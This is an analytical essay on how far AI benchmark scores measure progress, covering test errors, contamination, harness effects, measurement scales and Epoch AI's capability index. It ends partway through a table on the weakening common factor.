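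Scores are harder to interpret when the expected pattern does not appear. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be odd in a person. Either the tests are bad or a theory of human minds does not fit machines. He would usually suspect the tests first. If researchers revise the theory instead, they change what they mean by "reasoning", and a trend under the old meaning may not continue under the new one.

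For a claim about progress, I would not treat the three as exclusive choices, and the

 inferential question comes up whichever account one accepts, because people who point to rising scores always want to conclude something from them. All three accounts also take it for granted that a right answer earns a mark.

### Errors in the instrument

The tests in SWE-bench Verified often rejected correct solutions. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a fix for three.

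About 82 of the 500 problems in the full set, or 16%, are faulty. A system that wrote only correct repairs and never guessed a hidden requirement would therefore score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the test itself caused at least part of the slowdown on this benchmark.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the successor it had recommended. An AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken (27.4%), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct repairs, and others have tests so loose that incomplete repairs pass. The best score, 80.3%, means passing 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the system with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. OpenAI sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people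 trust, though it published examples from the first audit that outsiders can check.

FrontierMath had similar trouble. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version were higher across the board but the rankings were similar.

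Errors that affect every system alike would be expected to produce this result. If no system could score on the flawed 42% of problems, one able to solve every problem would score 58%, and one able to solve half would score 29%. The ranking would be right, but the gap would be 29 points instead of 50. Mixing versions is a larger danger. If a chart showed older systems on the first version and newer ones on the second, the weaker system's score could jump from 29% to 50% without any change in the system.

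A fault in a benchmark reverses the order of two systems only if it helps the worse one by more than the real gap between them. The missing function name in SWE-bench Verified could do this, because a system that remembered the name would pass, while one that was better at programming but had never seen the name would fail.

### Rising IQ scores

Psychologists have spent decades on a similar problem with intelligence tests. Average scores rose by about three IQ points per decade during the twentieth century, a pattern called the *Flynn effect* after the researcher James Flynn. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, but new test-takers who sit an old version usually score well above 100. Either people became more intelligent or something else made the tests easier for them.

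To tell these apart, psychologists check for *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way for all the groups or periods compared. A common model of a test score is

expected score = *τ* + *λ* × ability.

The *loading*, *λ*, is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. The *intercept*, *τ*, is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Suppose *λ* is 2 and *τ* is 10, so a person with an ability of 5 should score 20. If a later generation learns a test-taking trick that raises *τ* to 13, a person with the same ability should score 23. Anyone who assumed the test had stayed the same would conclude that ability had risen by 1.5 units.

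In this example the loading is 2 in both generations, so checking only the loadings would miss the problem. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, show why researchers also need to test the intercepts.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined score gains on five intelligence tests, including a Dutch adult test between 1967 and 1999 and a Dutch children's test between 1982 and 1993. They concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". Some, but not all, subtests favoured one generation by the same amount at every level of ability, as in the example above. The gains may still be real, but the rise in scores is not a clean measure of a rise in the abilities behind them.

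Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, later looked for the cause in how people work out their answers. They used a theory of that process to predict where invariance would fail between people of the same age born at different times, and tested the prediction on puzzles in which people find the next item in a series of letters or words. *To g or Not to g?* notes that some researchers think scores have begun to fall in developed countries, while others suspect that the apparent reversal comes from problems with the methods used.

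### What newer systems have already seen

Some differences between AI systems from 2023 and 2026 raise test scores without raising the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The best-known is *contamination*, in which a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description did not.

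Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score had risen in six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and older models may have benefited from contamination too, so nobody can simply subtract one number from the other. But an effect of this size could reverse the order of two neighbouring releases.

Before training a model, developers can check whether the training data overlaps with test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This can catch copied questions, but training data can also include the same kind of task as a test without including any of its questions.

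Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on tasks relevant to a benchmark. They argue that it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of it than others, though they do not consider it cheating. They propose giving every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it. When they did this, newer models largely lost their apparent advantage over older ones built with similar amounts of computing power.

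That result applies to models from before the first reasoning models, so it does not show how much of the more recent rise comes from practice. The adjustment also compares what models can do after equal preparation, while someone choosing a model today cares about what it can do as released. Practice on programming tasks is part of the improvement if it makes a model better at real programming, but it works like a higher intercept if it only teaches the model the format of the test.

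### Computing power and the harness

A model's score also depends on how long it can work on a problem and on the *harness*, the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

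ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled its score in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort in the Standard harness, but slightly worse in the Provider Adapter. Since the choice of harness can change which of one model's settings scores higher, it could presumably also change which of two companies' models scores higher.

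OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, but 38.3% once OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed its history instead of deleting the oldest part. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and thinks a future human-level AI should be able to cope with it. Both positions are reasonable, because testing with customer settings measures the product, while using the minimal interface comes closer to measuring the model by itself. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

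Reports sometimes omit which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, about eight times Sol's score instead of nearly thirteen.

The choice of harness also affects when a test seems finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a score of 99.9% as reaching the top of ARC-AGI-3, but in the Standard harness more than a third of the possible score remains.

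### Keeping the test the same

Benchmark makers usually guard against contamination by keeping questions private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it, so outsiders have to trust that this access does not affect the scores of OpenAI's models. Keeping questions private also means that fewer people can spot mistakes, and developers can still train on similar problems.

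Testers can also write new questions, an approach that helped expose the likely contamination of GSM8K. But if the new questions are harder than the old ones, a fall in scores is only weak evidence of contamination. Testers can check for this by giving both sets to a model too old to have seen either. If it also scores lower on the new set, that set is probably harder.

The most direct remedy is to test old and new systems again under one protocol. Epoch AI announced that it had added scores on the corrected FrontierMath problems for a selection of notable models, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's digest of online posts. Retesting avoids mixing scores from different versions of a benchmark, but the same protocol may still suit newer systems better. For example, FrontierMath allows a model up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem,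 which is of little use to an older model that can't keep track of so much text.

When no protocol is neutral, one can give the older system the better conditions and see whether it still scores lower. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning kept and its history condensed, while Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort without those advantages. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games. Astra still comes out ahead, but the size of its lead is much less certain because it depends on the settings. Astra's score is about 2.6 times Sol's if both have the helpful settings and eight times Sol's if neither does.

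## What kind of scale test scores give

Even if testers dealt with every faulty problem, leaked answer and unhelpful harness, so that every score was accurate, the scores would rank the systems without showing how far apart they are.

Take three imaginary systems, released a year apart, that score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same test.

| Scale | First system | Second system | Third system | First gain | Second gain | Progress seems to |
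|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 50 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 15 | slow down |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.56 | speed up |
| Probit | 0 | 0.84 | 1.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 | stay nearly steady |

The *odds* of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 and a score of 95% means odds of 19. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The *probit* scale converts a score of 80% to the point on a bell curve that has 80% of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the average.

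Raw points suit a customer who pays per solved problem. Log-odds better suit someone who has to clean up mistakes, since the second system makes two fifths as many as the first, and the third makes only a quarter as many as the second. The probit scale suits someone who believes that a system's performance varies around its true ability the way people's heights vary around the average. All three scales rank the systems in the same order and make the two-year gain larger than either one-year gain, but we can't tell from the scores alone which scale is right.

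Designers can also reverse which gain is larger in raw points without changing the systems. If the test had 100 problems and its designers added 100 more that only the third system could solve, the scores would become 25%, 40% and 97.5%, making the second gain almost four times the first. Lizka (2026) warns in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that designers may include many tasks of similar difficulty in a benchmark, which stretches that part of the scale. A model might also solve 60 new problems at once because they all required one skill it had lacked.

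### Sudden jumps in ability

AI researchers had a version of this argument in 2023. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

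Suppose each answer is a ten-digit number and a system must get every digit right. Our three systems get any single digit right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If mistakes on different digits are independent, they get 0.1%, 10.7% and 59.9% of whole answers right. Progress slows when measured by single digits, but when measured by whole answers, the first system can hardly do the task and the third does it most of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the first system would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability completely.

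Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted published results with finer measures, such as the probability a model gave to the right text, and most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they accepted some real discontinuities could exist. It reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures of small models, including the variety of words they use, and interprets these changes as signs of a genuine reorganisation.

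Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared each model's results on 12 sets of questions with its log loss on the training text. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the probability the models assigned to the right option showed the same threshold, even though it is a continuous measure.

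The results on a third measure, the *Brier score*, were less clear. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better, and it had already begun to improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues answer, correctly, that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing any more.

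Schaeffer's explanation works for tasks where a strict scoring rule hides gradual improvement, but it does not explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found. Models started to improve at that threshold, and their performance then rose gradually rather than jumping to a high level.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on an all-or-nothing measure but smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. For example, nine correct digits are useless in a password but quite good in an estimate of a country's population. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

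### From a score to an ability

Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains why better scoring alone would not settle how large the gains are. A claim about capability requires an inference from the score to what the test measured, such as success at answering mathematics questions, and then another from that to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

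Both links can be fairly loose for a claim about order. If you beat me on a mathematics test, you are probably better at mathematics, provided the test is reasonably reliable and relevant to the subject. Lewis says this holds as long as the correlations are positive, but the inference can be weak. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.9, their errors are independent and everything follows a bell curve. Then the higher scorer of two randomly chosen systems is the better one about 80% of the time. With correlations of 0.7, that falls to 66%.

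Claims about amounts need a much tighter link between score and ability. If ability is an unknown increasing function of the score, the scores show the order of abilities but not the size of the gaps between them. Occasionally the link is tight enough. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time measures very nearly what people mean by speed. Football is more typical. Running speed has a ratio scale and helps a player, but nobody thinks that a footballer who runs 10% faster is 10% better. Other parts of the game, such as vision, don't have a good measure.

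The value of a gain also depends on what the system is used for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it is right almost all the time, with scientific research, where even a low success rate could be transformative. If our three systems were flying aircraft, none would be usable, and the two gains would be worth about equally little. If they were making scientific breakthroughs, the first system might already provide most of the value.

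### Winning odds

Competitive games offer the best case for a real scale. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each player has a strength, and the chance that player A beats player B is

A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength).

A player with strength 2 has two-to-one odds of beating a player with strength 1, and so wins two thirds of the time. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with strength zero always loses. Strength is therefore on a ratio scale, though it measures only winning odds.

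The model can also be wrong. It requires that if A's odds against B are 2 and B's odds against C are 3, then A's odds against C are 6. It cannot fit games in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

*Elo ratings*, familiar from chess, are a logarithm of these strengths. Every tenfold increase in strength adds 400 Elo points, so a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so ratios of ratings are meaningless. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the expected result in chess also includes half the probability of a draw, and Lewis agreed.

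A benchmark can be treated as an opponent, with each right answer as a win for the system. If the test has strength 1, our three systems have strengths of 1, 4 and 19. They gain 3 units in the first year and 15 in the second, a fivefold acceleration, but in Elo points the gains are 241 and 271. Another commenter wrote, correctly, that steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. A reader on LessWrong, where Lewis cross-posted *General capability*, made much the same point about taking the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Lewis replied that the open question is whether capability is proportional to the original quantity or to its logarithm, which knowing how to convert between them doesn't answer.

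Chess rating systems once assumed the normal curve behind the probit scale, then switched to the logistic curve behind log-odds because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Detecting this difference took a very large number of games. Results on AI benchmarks are usually too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the two curves differ most, to show which curve fits better.

Lewis's second step is small for games, because ability at a game is almost the same thing as winning it, but it is much larger elsewhere. If one system beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but we can't infer that it is a thousand times better at programming. Odds also depend on how much luck the contest involves, even when ability stays the same. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will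 nearly always hire her, while one who only notices differences of 50% will often hire Bob.

The comparison has problems even in chess. The best chess programs never lose to people, which would make them infinitely stronger. Lewis says this is largely because the programs never make clear mistakes, and doubts that avoiding mistakes should count for nearly all of chess skill.

### What would earn equal units

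Length has equal units because we can lay two rods end to end and check whether together they match a third. We can't combine abilities this way. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that equal units can also come from *additive conjoint measurement*, which uses only the order of the results when two things vary together, such as which system takes a test and which test it takes.

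Suppose our second system scores 50% on a harder test. That matches the first system's score on the original test, so the extra difficulty exactly cancels the first year's gain. If the third system scores 80% on the harder test, matching the second system's score on the original, the same extra difficulty has cancelled the second year's gain, and the two gains are equal. A higher score would mean the second gain is larger, and a lower one would mean it is smaller. The third system should score 65% if raw points are the right units, about 79% if probits are, and about 83% if log-odds are.

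Raw points would be easy to tell from probits or log-odds. It would be much harder to tell probits from log-odds, because on a 500-question test, luck alone typically moves a score near 80% by about 1.8 points.

The answer should be the same whichever tests we use, so a single comparison is not enough. Suppose the systems had these scores on three tests.

| System | Easy test | Original test | Hard test |
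|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 50 | 30 |
| Second | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| Third | 98 | 95 | 70 |

These scores don't fit a single scale of ability and difficulty, even though the systems come in the same order on every test. The second system scores higher on the hard test (55) than the first does on the original (50), so its lead over the first is larger than the difference in difficulty between those tests. The first system scores higher on the easy test (75) than the third does on the hard one (70), so the third system's lead over the first is smaller than the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard tests. The third system's lead over the second must therefore be smaller than the difference in difficulty between the easy and original tests, so the second system should score higher on the easy test than the third does on the original. But the second scores 90 on the easy test, and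 the third scores 95 on the original.

No set of abilities and difficulties can be added to produce this table, however one stretches the percentages. The table violates a condition that Luce and Tukey called *cancellation*. If results satisfy cancellation and some more technical conditions (roughly, that there are enough intermediate cases and that no gap is infinitely larger than another), ability has an interval scale.

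Real benchmarks may fail earlier than that, because the systems must also rank in the same order on every test. Lizka describes a pattern on FrontierMath in which one system solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solves 60% and 5%. In December 2025, two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to show this pattern. If the difference is real, a single ability cannot explain it. One LessWrong commenter concluded that capability has many dimensions, and that a decent one-dimensional measure comes about by luck.

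The *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, has the additive form that Luce and Tukey required. It assumes that

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty.

In 1979 Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued that the model was a practical version of conjoint measurement, and many of its users have since claimed on this basis that it gives interval scales. If the model fits our example, the log-odds row of the first table is right and progress sped up.

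The claim holds only if every question distinguishes equally sharply between stronger and weaker test-takers, and most question sets don't meet this condition. Designers can discard the questions that don't fit, but then the good fit is partly a result of that selection. Lewis adds that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure the log-odds of answering the questions correctly, so ability would still have to be inferred from those log-odds.

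The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection. He argues that whether an attribute comes in amounts at all is an empirical question, which psychologists have mostly not tested before building their instruments. Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numbers according to a rule, and this made the omission easy to overlook. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that fitting a model like Rasch's does test whether the attribute comes in amounts, together with the rest of the model. They are right, but the test is weak when several different curves fit almost equally well.

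Michell also noticed that better measurement seems to destroy the Rasch model's interval scale. If test-takers made no chance errors, each would pass every question up to a certain difficulty and fail every harder one, so the results would give only an order. Lewis replies that losing the variation in a system's answers need not be an improvement, because a question it answers correctly 70% of the time carries more information than one it always passes. His reply works only if the variation comes from the system's ability and not from noise in the test.

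AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to investigate this because they can reset an AI system after each attempt, whereas a person who sees the same question a thousand times will remember it. Researchers could therefore estimate every entry in a table like the one above much more precisely for AI systems than for people, and check cancellation directly.

Romero and colleagues instead define a task's level by the share of the world's population that could do it. With a base of 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. They treat the levels as a ratio scale. Each step up is the same proportional increase in rarity, but rarity depends on people's circumstances as well as on the task. If schools taught more people to solve quadratic equations, those equations would drop to a lower level, and an unchanged system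 would move down with them.

### How thermometers became trustworthy

Temperature measurement once had the same problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, one needs to know the temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Lewis cites as grounds for some hope.

Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at those two points but not in between. In readings that Chang reproduces, when a mercury thermometer shows 50, an alcohol one shows 44 and a water one shows 26. Near freezing, a water thermometer can even give a lower reading at a higher temperature, because water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C.

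In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he changed the density of the air. That agreement was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly.

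Theory came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, so that the definition did not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then measured how far real gases depart from the ideal and found that the air thermometer needed only small corrections, so its scale nearly matched the theoretical one even though the two had been reached in quite different ways.

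Romero and colleagues mention temperature as an example of a scale that rests on consensus. Consensus settled the number of degrees between freezing and boiling at a hundred, but it could not have made the mercury thermometers agree. A commenter on Lewis's essay questioned whether even kelvins are the right units, since one could just as well treat the step from 10 K to 100 K as equal to the step from 100 K to 1,000 K. Thomson's first scale, from 1848, was roughly a logarithm of the one he later adopted. Thermodynamics left him a choice of units, but it specified exactly how to convert between them and what each one measured.

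Regnault's test would be easy to repeat with benchmarks. Two teams could write benchmarks to the same specification and give both to the same systems. If our three systems scored 50%, 80% and 95% on one and 50%, 70% and 95% on the other, their order would be the same on both, but the gaps between them would differ and so shouldn't be trusted.

Correlation between benchmarks is a much weaker check. A LessWrong commenter defended general measures of capability by noting that the ECI and METR's time horizons correlate at 0.85. Lewis accepted this as partial evidence that some systems are more capable across the board. But a high correlation is weak evidence about spacing. The water thermometer's readings correlate at 0.96 with the mercury thermometer's at five evenly spaced points from 0 to 100 on the mercury scale, even though the two differ by 24 degrees in the middle.

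Lewis expects AI to be harder to measure than temperature. The thermometers' scales were only modestly distorted relative to one another, while progress in AI looks like a straight line on some measures and an exponential curve on others. AI also has few fixed points like the boiling point of water, and people design new benchmarks to suit the systems of the day.

### Questions that need only an order

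Another LessWrong commenter asked whether any relevant measure had failed to improve, and suggested that if none had, the exact shape of the curve would usually not matter. Someone answered that AI writing has better grammar and a larger vocabulary than it used to but doesn't seem to be better writing. The first commenter replied that the largest models had still improved a little. Checking whether a measure has improved doesn't require equal units, and finding one that hasn't could overturn a claim that AI is improving at everything.

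The order of scores is also enough to measure a delay. If a rival company's system first reaches 80% seven months after our second system did, the rival is seven months behind on that test, whether scores are plotted as raw points, log-odds or probits. Lizka recommends comparisons of this kind because the doubtful units cancel out. Such comparisons stop working near the top of a test, where all systems eventually get the same score.

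Other proposals replace the scale with a prediction. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested listing the outcomes people care about and the things testers can measure, then continually checking how well the measurements predict the outcomes. Caruso, who runs the organisation Q16, plans to ask a panel concrete questions each quarter about what has changed in AI and to derive a single number between 0 and 1 from the answers. Caruso describes this number as the panel's collective judgement of the probability that AI is close to a defined threshold, and also plans to publish the panel's disagreements. A probability has a clear meaning that a capability score lacks, but somebody still has to define the threshold, and Caruso acknowledges that this problem is unsolved.

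## Combining many benchmarks into one number

Caruso's panel would reach its number by judgement, while Epoch AI calculates the ECI from test scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that combining benchmarks lets researchers compare AI models over periods long enough for any single benchmark to saturate.

### How the index works

Epoch AI starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the table. Averaging each row would be unfair, because a model that had taken only hard tests could rank below a weaker one that had taken only easy ones. Comparing models on a single benchmark doesn't work either, because GPT-2 and its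 predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

The solution comes from *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Education researchers use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation

expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

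- *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Capability here is a *latent variable*, which researchers infer from the scores because they can't observe it directly. The *link function* σ is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

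Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range. A model with an ECI score of 140 should therefore score lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but a model at 150 should score higher. The Rasch model rules out this reversal because it gives every question the same slope. The argument that Rasch scores have equal units therefore doesn't apply to the ECI, even if the ECI's equation fits well.

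Models that take more than one test let us compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a middle model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one, and a new model scores 73% on the hard test. If both tests have a slope of 1, the old model is level with the easy test's difficulty. The middle model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3 units harder. The new model is 1 unit above the hard test's difficulty, so it is 4 units above the old model, although the two never took the same test.

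If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model only 3 units above the old one. To estimate the slopes, researchers need several models' scores on both tests. If the log-odds gaps between those models are twice as wide on one test as on the other, the first test's slope is twice as steep.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers this way, using about five times as many scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. It publishes the average and a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable it is. The Bayesian version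 also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If noise typically moves a score of 50% by 10 points on some benchmark, it should move a score of 90% by about 6.

No amount of data can determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope also leaves the scores the same. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead uses its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

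Under the current method, these two anchors have no uncertainty, and the range for every other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI has also published an interval of 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5, so that interval must come from a different calculation.

The fit doesn't use release dates or the computing power that went into a model, so it doesn't assume that ECI rises over time. ECI could have stayed flat or declined. The fit does assume that every slope is positive, so a higher score on any of the benchmarks counts towards more capability. The straightness of the rise is less certain than its direction, because it depends on the link function.

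### Whether one number is enough

Giving each model a single capability number implies that a model with a higher expected score on a programming benchmark should also have a higher expected score on a mathematics benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their equation accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

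Epoch AI has also compared how benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A *rank correlation* is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 by another count in the same analysis), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common, which makes their correlations unreliable, because two unrelated tests of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

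*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then finds further sums that account for what is left. Greg Burnham applied it to the ECI's data in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave all the benchmarks he listed positive weights of similar size. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at *agentic* tasks, which involve carrying out a series of actions, and bad at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because a colleague noticed that the five models scoring highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

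Burnham had to fill the empty cells before he could run the analysis, and he used the scores of similar models. This may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger common factor. It used factor analysis, a related technique, on 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. But the benchmarks people usually run may resemble one another more than tasks in general do. The researchers also adapted three psychological tests for AI models. Scores on one of them, a set of picture puzzles in which the model works out the missing piece of a pattern, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They tested only ten models, so this is weak evidence that a single number leaves out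 some abilities.

### How the trend helps create the common factor

A strong common factor does not require a common ability. Suppose three imaginary models from 2023 and three from 2026 have these scores.

| Year | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 30, 40 | 40, 30, 20 |
| 2026 | 70, 80, 90 | 90, 80, 70 |

Within each year, the better a model is at programming, the worse it is at translation. But if we put all six together, the correlation between the two skills is 0.81, and one component accounts for 90% of the variation. Developers could have improved the two skills through separate work. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

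*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured how much of the common factor comes from the upward trend in scores over time. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, and repeated the analysis using only the difference between each model's score and the score expected for its date. The component's share dropped to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. The trend therefore accounts for some of the common factor in these data, but not most of it.

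Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since 2024, as developers began building specialised reasoning models. Krakauer bases this on separate analyses of four periods, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of the largest component | Lowest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 50% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 25% |
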